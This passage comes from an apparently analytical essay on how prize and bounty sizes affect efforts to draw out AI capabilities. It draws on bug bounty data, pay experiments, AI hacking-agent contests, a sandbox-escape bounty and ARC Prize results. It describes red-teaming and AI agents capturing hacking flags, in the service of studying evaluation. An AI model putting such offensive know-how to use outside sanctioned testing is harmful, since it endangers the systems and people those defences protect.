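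Google's veterans may have made a milder version of this switch. Some people also report flaws they happen upon whatever the reward, which helps keep the overall count steady. An average over all bugs mixes these groups and mostly reflects common bugs that are easy to find.

A capability ceiling depends on the best result anyone can get, so how rare finds respond to prize size matters more to an evaluator. Suppose Tier 0 bugs turn up at random around a steady average. The chance of finding at least one in a month is then about 28% at the old rate of 0.33 a month and 96% at the new rate of 3.33. These are values of Kaur's q₁, the chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the same flaws were there to find in both periods, a one-month bounty at the old prices would most likely have found none, even though people later found 20 in six months at the new prices. An evaluator who starts at a 50%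 probability that such flaws exist should move to about 42% after an empty month at the old prices and to about 3% after one at the new prices.

Not all of Google's results fit this account. Besides the tier, which describes the target, reviewers rate each bug's severity, which describes the attack. The elasticity for bugs of high or critical severity was only 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65). However, those bugs were not rare, making up more than a quarter of the total before the increase, compared with about 1% for Tier 0.

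Google also raised rewards most for the targets it cared about most, and people shifted their effort to those targets. This is evidence about the effect of relative rewards within one programme. A contest with a single target can't redirect entrants from one target to another, so a bigger prize has to attract people away from other work, as Google may have done with its productive newcomers.

### What exploit brokers pay

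Exploit brokers buy flaws and resell them, sometimes to attackers. Wang and colleagues say that brokers' offers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than bounties, though brokers want a much narrower range of flaws. Ten times Google's top reward would be about $1 million. Earlier research cited by Zrahia and colleagues also found that the criminal market and the grey market, where brokers operate, both pay distinctly more than bounty programmes.

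Hacking contests publish their prizes, which can be compared with bug bounties. At Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, a team earned $175,000 for breaking out of the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser, according to the organiser, the Zero Day Initiative (2026). That is more than ten times Google's average payment for a Tier 0 bug, but the team had to chain four bugs into an attack that worked on the day. Another team ran out of time trying to exploit OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Their failure is poor evidence that Codex was secure, since they might have succeeded with more time.

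When a broker offers $1 million for a flaw, raising the bounty from $10,000 to $100,000 won't persuade someone who cares only about money to report it. It may persuade people who have found flaws no broker wants, or who refuse to sell to brokers. Sridhar and Ng found some indirect evidence that people sell flaws elsewhere. Financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, which might be because criminals can easily make money from flaws in a bank's software. Banks may also have better security, and the estimate is uncertain.

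Researchers also withhold flaws for reasons other than money. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 leading HackerOne researchers in which nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a model built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, also concludes that price alone does not control the market. It recommends paying for tools for finding flaws, as a more efficient way for defenders to deplete attackers' stock of flaws.

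### Bounties in 2026

OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Then, in November 2026, it raised its more ordinary rewards. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and bonuses can bring the largest payout to $172,000, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). These rewards are for flaws in OpenAI's software; jailbreaks have separate bounties.

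If Google's overall elasticity applied, quadrupling the reward would bring OpenAI roughly 50% to 60% more bugs. But the eventual figures won't isolate the effect of the larger reward, because OpenAI's engineers also use the company's models to find and fix flaws, leaving fewer for outsiders to find.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and AI agents, has run two bounties with pools of about $1 million. In December 2025 it offered $50,000 for each new way of getting past its firewall. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that 116 researchers took part, and that the company paid out more than $1 million and updated the firewall 20 times in 48 hours. Such firewalls look for patterns in traffic, and attackers can disguise an attack in many ways, so a fast, well-paid search found many ways through.

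In August 2026 Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where customers run code written by AI agents. The offer lasted two weeks and paid at most $50,000 per report. The chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he hoped to show "what frontier models can and cannot do" against real defences, as The Stack reported. One escape would be enough to show what models can do. A claim about what they cannot do would be an upper bound based on two weeks of work for at most $50,000 a report. At that maximum reward, someone who values an hour at $100 should stop when the chance of success in the next hour falls below 1 in 500. For a single $1 million prize, the same person should continue until the chance falls below 1 in 10,000.

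Other companies cut back in 2026 because people were using AI to send them many worthless reports. On October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google as saying that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the vast majority were not valid. Google had warned about the problem in March, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Apple has limited how many reports each researcher can submit, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Mitchell (2026) in *Apple Caps Bug Bounty Program After AI Floods It With Fake Bugs*.

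Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) describes new rules for Firefox that favour original research over results that existing tools or Mozilla's own checks already produce. GitHub (2026) split its programme into a public one and an invitation-only one. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that from July 27 a critical flaw earns $10,000 in the public programme. It previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. Members of the invitation-only programme get at least $30,000 for a critical flaw. Researchers can qualify for membership with one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium ones or seven low ones. People without a track record can submit up to four reports at first.

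GitHub's design makes sense if the best researchers respond to pay and most others don't, which is roughly what the Google and HackerOne evidence suggests. But it could put off skilled outsiders like those who joined Google's programme in 2024, because their first critical find would earn only a third of the top rate.

These changes also matter for null results, because a successful attack counts only if someone submits it and a reviewer recognises it. When a programme limits submissions or has a long queue, a real finding may never reach the organiser. An estimate of q₁ should account for this possibility as well as for how hard people searched.

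### Whether the older elasticities still hold

Wang and colleagues say their results measure human effort before AI bug-hunting tools came out, and they expect those tools to change bug hunting dramatically. The cost of an attempt has already fallen a lot. SEC-bench's *OpenCode (v1.14.19) + Kimi K2.6 (high)* lists results for an AI agent working on bugs with known bounties. The agent spent $5.32 demonstrating a bug with a $20,000 bounty and 37 cents demonstrating one with a $7,000 bounty. But overall it solved bugs worth only $53,000 out of a pool of about $1.54 million, and only 12 of the 62 demonstrations that the benchmark checked worked.

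Those figures help explain why there are so many bad reports. If a run costs $5 and a valid report pays $20,000, running the agent and submitting everything it produces is profitable even if only 1 report in 3,000 is valid. The programme has to check the other 2,999. A higher reward therefore attracts more bad reports as well as more good ones. This was much less of a problem when a plausible report took hours to write.

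When attempts are cheap, the size of the reward should matter less for easy flaws, because almost any bounty covers a $5 run and people will already have made the attempt. But if each $5 run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular hard flaw, finding it costs $50,000 on average, more than a $20,000 reward would cover but less than a $100,000 one. The pattern in Google's data, a weak response to reward size overall and a strong one for the rarest bugs, could therefore carry over to AI systems even if the specific numbers differ.

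The people who joined Bugcrowd in 2020 had different training and habits, and they still mostly found the same flaws. People who run the same few AI models on the same target will probably duplicate each other's findings even more, so a larger prize could pay for a lot of computing time but produce few new discoveries.

New data could settle some of these questions, and OpenAI's reward increase is an obvious case to study. Repeating the Google study will be harder because Google has partly closed its open-source programme, one of the two that Wang and colleagues used for comparison.

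## What experiments and coding contests show about pay and performance

Google's records could not show whether higher rewards made people work harder or attracted more skilled people. Experiments can help separate these effects because researchers decide who gets which offer. A larger prize can improve a contest's best result by attracting more entrants, attracting better ones, or getting more work out of each one. If researchers recruit people first and then set their pay at random, the groups are alike in size and skill, so a difference in scores reflects how people worked. To measure the effect on entry, researchers have to vary the reward in an open market, where people see the offer and decide whether to take it.

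### How much harder people work for more money

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, recruited 9,861 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Participants had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn, earning a point for each pair, and received $1 whatever they scored. DellaVigna and Pope randomly assigned about 550 people to each of 18 versions of the task. People with no bonus averaged 1,521 points. A bonus of 1 cent per 100 points raised the average by a third, to 2,029, but a bonus ten times as large added only another 7%.

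The elasticity of effort between those two bonuses is about 0.03. This implies a k of about 34 in the earlier cost formula, cy^k, so doubling one's score would multiply the cost by 17 billion, which means nobody can do it. A pilot study had already suggested that 3,500 points was the physical limit.

Motives other than money also mattered. Comparing people with other participants, or stressing that the task was important, raised scores by 15% to 21% over those in the version with no bonus.

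One of the 18 versions resembled a contest because it offered a small chance of a large payment. For every 100 points, participants had a 1% chance of earning $1, which averages out to 1 cent. They averaged 1,896 points, 7% fewer than people guaranteed 1 cent per 100 points and about the same as people guaranteed a tenth of a cent. An entrant's expected payoff may therefore overstate how strongly a prize motivates them.

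*Payoffs in Contests*, by Boudreau, Menietti and Lakhani, found that competitors tend to overvalue large prizes and undervalue small ones. Competitors also placed substantial value on taking part, separate from the prize, but this value fell sharply when a high cash payout came with a strong chance to signal ability. If so, an organiser can't simply add the value of reputation to the value of the prize, as the earlier example did when it valued reputation at $20,000.

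### When small payments backfire

Paying people for something they already enjoy or believe in can weaken their own reasons for doing it, an effect known as crowding out. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question quiz. They paid every student 60 shekels for attending and offered each of four groups of 40 a different rate per correct answer.

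| Pay per correct answer (shekels) | Average score | Average of the ten best | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 | 43.0 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 23.1 | 40.1 | 50 |
| 1 | 34.7 | 45.5 | 49 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 50 |

The group paid 0.1 shekels did worse on average than the unpaid group, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Much of the gap came from students who didn't try. Eight students in the 0.1-shekel group scored zero, compared with four in the unpaid group. The best score was nearly the same in all four groups, so an evaluator who saw only that score would have learned almost the same thing from each. But the quiz had only 50 questions, which left the best students no room to do better for more money.

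In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students went door to door collecting for charity, with 30 pairs in each group. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs on a 1% commission collected 154, and pairs on a 10% commission collected 219. Strong performers also collected less on the 1% commission, where the ten best pairs averaged 28% less than the ten best unpaid pairs.

Organisers may not expect that a small payment can produce worse results than none. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to choose the pay of a quiz-taker whose correct answers would earn them money. Forty-six chose to pay 0.1 shekels per correct answer out of their earnings, though paying nothing would probably have got them a better score.

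DellaVigna and Pope also tested whether very low pay crowds out motivation, by offering one group 1 cent per 1,000 points. That group scored 24% more than people with no bonus, almost exactly what a model without crowding out predicted. The 208 academic experts who forecast the results expected crowding out of about 12% on average.

The two results may differ because the participants had different motives. Mechanical Turk workers come to earn money, so a tiny bonus doesn't change how they see the job, whereas students collecting for charity may have had better reasons than a 1% commission. Gneezy and Rustichini similarly suggest that once somebody mentions pay, people treat the task as paid work and judge whether the pay is enough. If that is right, a token prize is riskier in an AI contest that relies on hobbyists, or on people worried about AI, than in one that relies on professional hackers.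 However, the evidence for crowding out is much weaker than its fame suggests, and DellaVigna and Pope's groups were more than ten times as large as Gneezy and Rustichini's.

### Very large stakes

*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) examined whether too much money can hurt performance. In the experiment, 87 residents of a rural Indian town played six games that tested creativity, concentration or motor skill. Depending on their group, players could earn up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. The top figure was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month. Players reached the "very good" level in 26% of games at the lowest stakes, 22% at the middle stakes and 6% at the highest.

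In one game, the player had to fit nine quarter-circles into a frame, and finishing within two minutes counted as "very good". The published percentages imply that 7 of 28 people did this when offered 4 rupees, 10 of 30 when offered 40, and none of 29 when offered 400. Someone who saw only the group offered 400 rupees might have concluded that nobody could solve the puzzle in two minutes.

Ariely and colleagues then tested 24 students at MIT. Raising the maximum payment for four minutes' work from $30 to $300 improved their key-pressing but lowered their scores at finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten. In another experiment, having an audience also lowered scores. Students in Chicago solved 1.16 of every three anagrams in private and 0.67 in front of the group.

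A larger experiment found no such harm, but little benefit either. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, such as working out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Raising the maximum bonus from $1.30 to $130, more than a month's income for most of them, made students spend about 40% longer on the problems. Their accuracy improved slightly on one of the six kinds of task, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, and did not detectably change on the other five. The 68 researchers and students asked to predict the results had expected performance to improve by about 25%.

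Time limits may explain why only one of these studies found that high stakes hurt performance. The players in India and at MIT worked against a clock or had a fixed number of tries, while the students in Nairobi could slow down. If time limits are the reason, high stakes would probably do more harm to a team at a live event such as Pwn2Own, with an audience and a deadline, than to an entrant with weeks to work on an AI system.

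Enke and colleagues suspect that their students lacked the right way of looking at the problem and could not find it by trying harder. Within each pay group, students who took longer did hardly any better. This makes it hard to correct a contest result for hours worked, because extra hours from people with the wrong approach may add almost nothing.

### Who enters for a larger prize

Everyone in those experiments had already agreed to take part. In *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014) varied the reward on Taskcn, a Chinese website where anyone could submit a solution to a posted task and the winner took the prize. In June 2009 they posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks of similar difficulty, each with a randomly chosen prize of either 100 yuan (about $15) or 300 yuan (about $44). Graders who did not know the purpose of the study rated the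 entries on a seven-point scale.

The larger prize attracted about ten more translations per task, but seven of those were worthless, mostly machine translations or copies of other people's entries. Valid translations rose from about four to six per task, and valid programs from about three to five. These rounded figures give an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 with respect to prize size, roughly double that of bug reports. Counting all submissions would misrepresent effort, as it did for the bounty programmes that AI-written reports overwhelmed.

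The average quality of valid translations rose by 0.33 points. The best translation improved by 0.29 points, but that estimate is only weakly significant. The best program scored 5.00 at the higher prize and 4.78 at the lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues compared entries by the same person at different prizes to find out why quality rose. The difference in quality was close to zero (−0.03 points). Quality rose because the larger prize attracted people who did better work throughout the experiment. In translation tasks where the researchers had not planted an entry of their own, the typical entrant at the higher prize also had a better record of past wins.

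This is the clearest evidence here that a prize can improve results by changing who enters, but it doesn't rule out extra effort. The standard error on the comparison within each person is 0.13, so the larger prize could have improved an individual's work by more than 0.2 points. Nobody recorded hours, and people may have worked longer without producing better translations, as the students in Nairobi did. Liu and colleagues posted tasks at both prizes every day, so some good translators may have chosen the 300-yuan tasks over the 100-yuan ones. If every prize had tripled, the site might have gained fewer good translators.

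Liu and colleagues also planted a high-quality translation early in some contests. Valid entries then averaged 0.62 points lower, and the best was 0.53 points lower, a bigger change than tripling the prize produced. Experienced users tended to stay away, and those who entered submitted worse work than they did elsewhere. An AI developer that publishes its own strong result before a contest might deter the people it wants to attract. But entrants can build on a published scaffold more easily than on a finished translation.

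Ordinary contest records can't replace this kind of experiment, because sponsors offer more for harder tasks. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study of 157 Taskcn tasks in which the reward rose with the skill required. A contest with a $1 million prize may end without a winner because its target is harder than that of a $10,000 contest, so comparing the two could wrongly suggest that larger prizes don't help. Taskcn's records, which share this limitation, suggest that each further increase in reward attracts fewer additional people. *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) derived a model in which participation grows with the logarithm of the reward. The model fitted the site's experienced users better than its users as a whole.

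### What extra rivals do to the best result

The theory described earlier predicts that extra rivals make each contestant work less but make an outstanding result more likely. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms. The data cover 9,661 contests but only 645 problems, because separate groups of different sizes worked on the same problem at the same time.

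Scores fell across the whole range, from weak entries to strong ones, when contestants faced more rivals. The best score fell less than the others, and the effect depended on how uncertain the problem was. Boudreau and colleagues treated a problem as more uncertain if its solution drew on more areas of knowledge, since problems within a single area usually have an established method. On the less uncertain problems, the drop in effort outweighed the benefit of extra attempts. On the most uncertain ones, effort dropped less and the best score rose as more people competed.

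*Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* explains why having more competitors may not discourage the strongest entrants. It uses data from TopCoder contests from 2005 to 2007, in which 2,775 programmers faced randomly assigned rivals. In its model, one more rival hardly affects the weakest programmers, because they have almost no chance of winning anyway. Those of middling ability face many close competitors and reduce their effort when another arrives. The most able usually win without full effort, and a larger field gives them a reason to work harder to stay ahead. The TopCoder results follow this pattern.

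In both TopCoder studies, the number of rivals varied, so neither measures the effect of a larger prize. The extra rivals came from the same pool of programmers, whereas a larger prize might attract a different sort of person, as it did on Taskcn. That could matter more than how many people compete.

### What carries over to AI systems

Key-pressing experiments are a poor model for elicitation because they fix the time, the method and the people, so more money can only make participants press faster. Someone testing what an AI system can do can choose how many evenings to spend on it, buy computing time and switch methods. The elasticity of effort in an AI contest is therefore probably far higher than 0.03. High stakes may also do less harm there than in the Indian games, because nerves don't affect how an automated agent runs once an entrant has built it.

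Getting the best performance from a new AI model is more like TopCoder's most uncertain problems than like translation. Nobody knows in advance which prompt, scaffold or training method will work best, and the work can draw on several fields at once. The evidence favours admitting many entrants for problems like that. Liu and colleagues chose translation because skill and effort largely decide the result, with little uncertainty about method, so their findings may understate what extra entrants add to an open-ended search.

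None of these experiments varied the prize for an open-ended search, so an evaluator has to combine results from different settings. Suppose, as in the earlier bounty example, that contestants together have a 20% chance of finding a flaw if it exists, and that tripling the prize increases the number of serious entrants by half, as it did for Taskcn translations. If the new entrants are as skilled as the others and everyone searches independently, the chance of finding the flaw rises only to 28%.

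Better entrants could make a much larger difference. If each new entrant were as effective as five existing ones, the chance of finding the flaw would rise to 54%. Finding no flaw would then lower the estimated probability of danger from 50% to 31%, compared with 42% if the new entrants were only as good as the existing ones.

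## What contests to draw out AI capabilities show

In those experiments researchers controlled the reward, but nobody was working on an AI system. Contests to draw out AI capabilities don't isolate the effect of prize size, because organisers set one prize for each event, and the models, tasks and entrants have all changed by the next. The records still provide some evidence about effort, since several entrants have described how long they worked, what limited them and when they stopped.

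### Palisade's two hacking contests

Palisade held its first contest on 14–16 March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to attempt the same 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Petrov and Volkov picked challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine. They wanted AI to solve about half of them, and judged the difficulty by how Palisade's React&Plan agent had done on older challenges.

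| Agent | Entered by | Solved, of 20 | Rank among all teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | start-up | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | AI developer | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | individual | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | researchers | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | individual | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 66 |

Four of the seven agents each solved 19 challenges, though Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports five of eight. The best agent finished in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams.

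CAI is the 500-hour agent mentioned earlier, and Imperturbable is the 17-hour one. Even if CAI's developers had won the whole prize pool, they would have earned only $15 an hour. They won $750, or $1.50 an hour, according to Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*. CAI is an open-source tool that grew out of PhD research, and its developers at the company Alias Robotics entered it in five competitions that year. Palisade got the benefit of those 500 hours for very little money, but a contest on a subject where no such tool existed might get less work for the same prize.

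The 17 hours, by contrast, understate the work behind Imperturbable, because a count of entrants' hours leaves out the work that went into the public tools they started with. Imperturbable's developer started from EnIGMA, an existing hacking scaffold, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and spent the 17 hours adjusting them. For instance, the developer prompted the model to inspect each task carefully before choosing a strategy, and not to guess flags.

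The test may also have been too easy to separate the two teams by score. Each solved 19 of the 20 challenges, which left almost no room for improvement. Teams with equal scores were ranked by speed, so CAI's extra work may have helped it finish ahead of Imperturbable. The result sets a lower bound of 19 out of 20 but provides very little evidence about how performance rises with effort.

The outsiders did not beat Palisade's best score either, since its own Claude Code entry, an off-the-shelf agent with a prompt for this kind of challenge, also solved 19. The larger difference was between Palisade's two agents. If Palisade had tested only React&Plan, it would have reported a score of 70% when it could easily have reached 95%.

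Palisade invited nine start-ups, three research groups and two leading AI developers. None of the start-ups accepted, but one research group and one developer did. The 14 invitations produced two entries, fewer than came from people Palisade hadn't invited.

The top AI score was much lower in a second contest a week later. Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box event, had 62 challenges and drew 8,129 human teams but only two AI teams, Palisade and the developers of CAI. CAI solved 20 challenges, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Palisade's best was its Claude Code agent, which had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest. About two-thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required connecting to a remote machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. If CAI had not entered, the top AI score would have been 8% instead of 32%.

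CAI could also have scored much higher, but its developers switched it off after three hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it was in 22nd place at the time and had fallen to 859th by the end of the contest. Petrov and Volkov used data from the contest to estimate that AI could solve challenges that take a typical participant about an hour. CAI might have solved longer ones if it had kept running, so this estimate is also better treated as a lower bound.

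Petrov and Volkov give $7,500 as both the first contest's prize pool and the total for the two contests, which suggests that the second had no separate prize for AI teams. That may be why fewer AI teams entered the second contest. They also had only a week to prepare for an unfamiliar kind of challenge.

### Hacking contests with larger prizes

In November 2025 Hack The Box ran Neurogrid, a three-day contest with 36 challenges containing 45 flags. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security) reports that 156 AI teams registered and 120 attempted at least one challenge. CAI won with 41 flags. Its developers describe a $50,000 top prize, but *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), written by the entrant who came fifth, says the top three teams shared $50,000 in AI credits.

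Palisade's $7,500 had drawn five outside teams. Taking the two contests at face value, the elasticity of entry with respect to the prize is

ln(120/5) / ln(50,000/7,500) ≈ 1.7,

several times higher than the figures for bug bounties or Taskcn. It is not believable as an effect of money. Eight months had passed, during which models and agent software improved a great deal, and Neurogrid let people supervise their agents where Palisade had required full autonomy.

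0ca solved 38 flags and says money, time and health were limiting factors. 0ca started with a free model, which solved eight challenges, and moved to stronger ones gradually to avoid wasting money. From experience, 0ca had come to think that models could not solve the hard challenges. On the last day 0ca tried Codex with GPT-5.1 for the first time, and it solved four more challenges, two of them rated hard. This is the stopping problem from the discussion of bounties. Entrants also have to pay for models before any prize is awarded. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025*, a contest for hacking agents, addressed this by offering entrants up to $100 a month in model credits, which helps people who can't afford to spend money they might not win back.

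CAI's progress at Neurogrid gives a rough idea of how an agent's score grows with running time. It had 10,517 points after 64 minutes, 20,842 after six hours and 33,917 after 43 hours. A logarithmic curve through the first two scores predicts about 32,600 for the third. Each doubling of the running time added between 4,100 and 4,600 points. That is close to the logarithmic growth expected for the best of many attempts, but it may simply be because agents tend to finish the easy challenges first. Three scores from one agent are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

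The top human team solved three challenges that no AI team solved. Two of the three involved exploiting a running program. 0ca thinks models struggle with this kind of task because debugging tools produce so much text that it uses up their working memory. If every team had that problem, the failure of 120 teams is much weaker evidence than 120 independent failures would be.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $29.5 million in prizes for its AI Cyber Challenge, nearly 4,000 times Palisade's pool. Entrants built systems that find and repair software flaws, so the results measure something different from flags captured in a weekend, and the two contests can't be used together to estimate how performance changes with prize size. DARPA's prizes do show how much a sponsor may pay people to build new technology, whereas Palisade mostly needed entrants to bring what they already had.

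### Anthropic's entries in human competitions

Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven cybersecurity competitions in 2025 to find out how capable they were, so prize money probably had little influence on its effort. *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (Anthropic, 2025) reports results ranging from the top 3% at PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, to no solved challenges at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests.

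One of the seven was Palisade's first contest, where Claude solved 19 challenges and finished 30th, the position listed for FCT. The employee running Claude was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed eight positions higher if it had started on time. In an earlier competition, staff had accidentally given Claude an outdated version of a tool it needed. At PicoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher typed the challenges into an ordinary chat window, and did far better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Claude's results depended on such details even though Anthropic had every reason to know how to use its own model.

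More time did not always help much. In a competition run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days, falling from 4th place to 39th. Anyone adjusting that score for time spent would need to account for how early most of the solutions came.

The two zeros are weak null results. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so the contest was so hard that a poor entrant and a moderately good one could get the same score. Palisade's contest was so easy that good and excellent entrants could score the same. The results also went out of date quickly. 0ca notes that the best Claude model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 20% to 86% in the ten months before Neurogrid.

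### The ARC Prize

The longest record of AI contests with changing prizes comes from contests that don't test dangerous capabilities. In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. A solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Contestants submit software, which the organisers run on puzzles they have kept secret. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) covers the history up to 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results.

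| Year | Test | Prize pool | Teams | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | $20,000 | 913 | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | over $1 million | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | $1 million | 1,455 | 24.0% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | $2 million | 8,466 | 91.25% and 72.56% |

Between 2020 and 2024 the pool grew about fiftyfold and the number of teams by 57%, which gives an elasticity of entry of

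ln(1,430/913) / ln(50) ≈ 0.11.

On these figures, doubling the pool would bring in about 8% more teams. But most of the 2024 money was for reaching 85%, which nobody did. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists $600,000 for reaching that score, $50,000 for the best scores and $75,000 for papers. An entrant who thought 85% was out of reach was competing for a share of the $50,000, only two and a half times the 2020 pool. Using $50,000 as the 2024 pool gives an elasticity of 0.49.

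The increase from 913 to 1,430 teams over four years is almost exactly what free entry predicts in a Tullock contest, where the number of entrants grows as the square root of the prize. If the prize is taken to have grown 2.5 times, the rule predicts 1,444 teams. The close match is probably luck, since interest in AI also grew enormously in those years. If the prize is taken to have grown fiftyfold, the same rule predicts about 6,500 teams, more than four times as many.

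The 2025 round also fits this reading. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a $1 million pool that included $700,000 for reaching 85% and, once again, $50,000 for the best scores. The number of teams hardly changed from the previous round.

In 2026 it rose almost sixfold. ARC Prize had doubled the pool, so the elasticity for that one step is about 2.5, or about 1.5 if every team entered both contests and appears twice in the total. It had also changed the terms. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains, the grand prize would go to the top score that year, because it was the last official contest to use that test. A large sum that had depended on an apparently impossible target became money that somebody was sure to win. Better tools for writing software may have brought in more teams too. Submissions per team barely moved, at 12 in 2024, 10 in 2025 and 12 in 2026, so the growth was in the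 number of people trying. (Submissions are a poor measure of work, though, since a team can spend a month on one.)

### Why the scores can't be compared across prizes

The scores in the table don't isolate the effect of prize size. They rose 33 points when the pool grew from $20,000 to $1 million, then fell 30 points in another $1 million contest in 2025 because that contest used ARC-AGI-2, a harder test. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

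Progress in methods explains part of the earlier rise. Two contests in 2022 and 2023 offered $100,000 each, five times the 2020 pool, yet by early 2024 the record had reached only 33%. During the 2024 contest, the team MindsAI raised its score from 33% to 55.5% by refining a technique it had pioneered the year before, which trains a model further on each puzzle's examples before the model answers. The larger prize may have encouraged other teams to copy and improve the technique, but nobody knows how high they would have scored if the prize had been $100,000.

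The table omits MindsAI's score of 55.5% because the rules required winners to publish their code, and the team chose to give up the prize instead. The organisers still saw the score. In a bounty where people submit only what they want to be paid for, a team that made the same choice would submit nothing, and the organisers would not know about its result.

The winning score can also understate what the contestants achieved collectively. Chollet and colleagues found that the 2020 entries combined could have scored 49%, while the best single entry scored 20%. Contestants had used different methods to solve different puzzles, so an evaluator who looked only at the leaderboard would have missed more than half of what they could solve together. A capability contest can avoid this cheaply by recording every task that at least one contestant solved, or by paying someone to merge the entries afterwards.

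The ARC-AGI-2 rounds of 2025 and 2026 come closest to a fair comparison, since both used the same test and ran entries on four chips of the same type. The winning score rose from 24% to 91.25%. In 2025 nobody reached 85%, and the $700,000 prize went unclaimed. Within 13 months four teams had passed that score, so the unclaimed prize did not mean that AI systems had reached a limit.

More money and more teams may have contributed to higher scores, but so did better models. Entries run without internet access, so contestants depend on models they can download. The 2025 winner used one with 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a 2026 entry that compressed a 176-billion-parameter model to fit the contest's hardware and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary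 design and training choices, and doesn't try to separate their effects from the model's.

Systems outside the contest had already shown that 24% was far below what AI could do. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, and that a scaffold built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 a task. The contest winner's software cost 20 cents a task. Entrants had done well within tight limits on computing. An evaluator worried about someone with $30 to spend per task would have needed different rules more than a larger prize.

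Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions. In March 2026 the best commercial models scored below 1%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves. These systems couldn't compete for the prize because they don't run offline. In the earlier example, a tenfold prize added between 2 and 12 points to a best score, so a few months of model progress can easily hide the effect of any plausible change in prize.

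### No random assignment of prizes

None of these contests assigned its prize at random. Each organiser chose an amount to suit its budget and target, and every entrant saw the same offer. The Taskcn experiment is still the closest evidence on how a larger prize changes the best entry.

A proper experiment would need many contests, because best scores vary so much by chance. Suppose an organiser randomly assigned either a standard prize or one ten times as large to comparable contests, and compared the average best scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of contests needed at each prize is about

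n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²,

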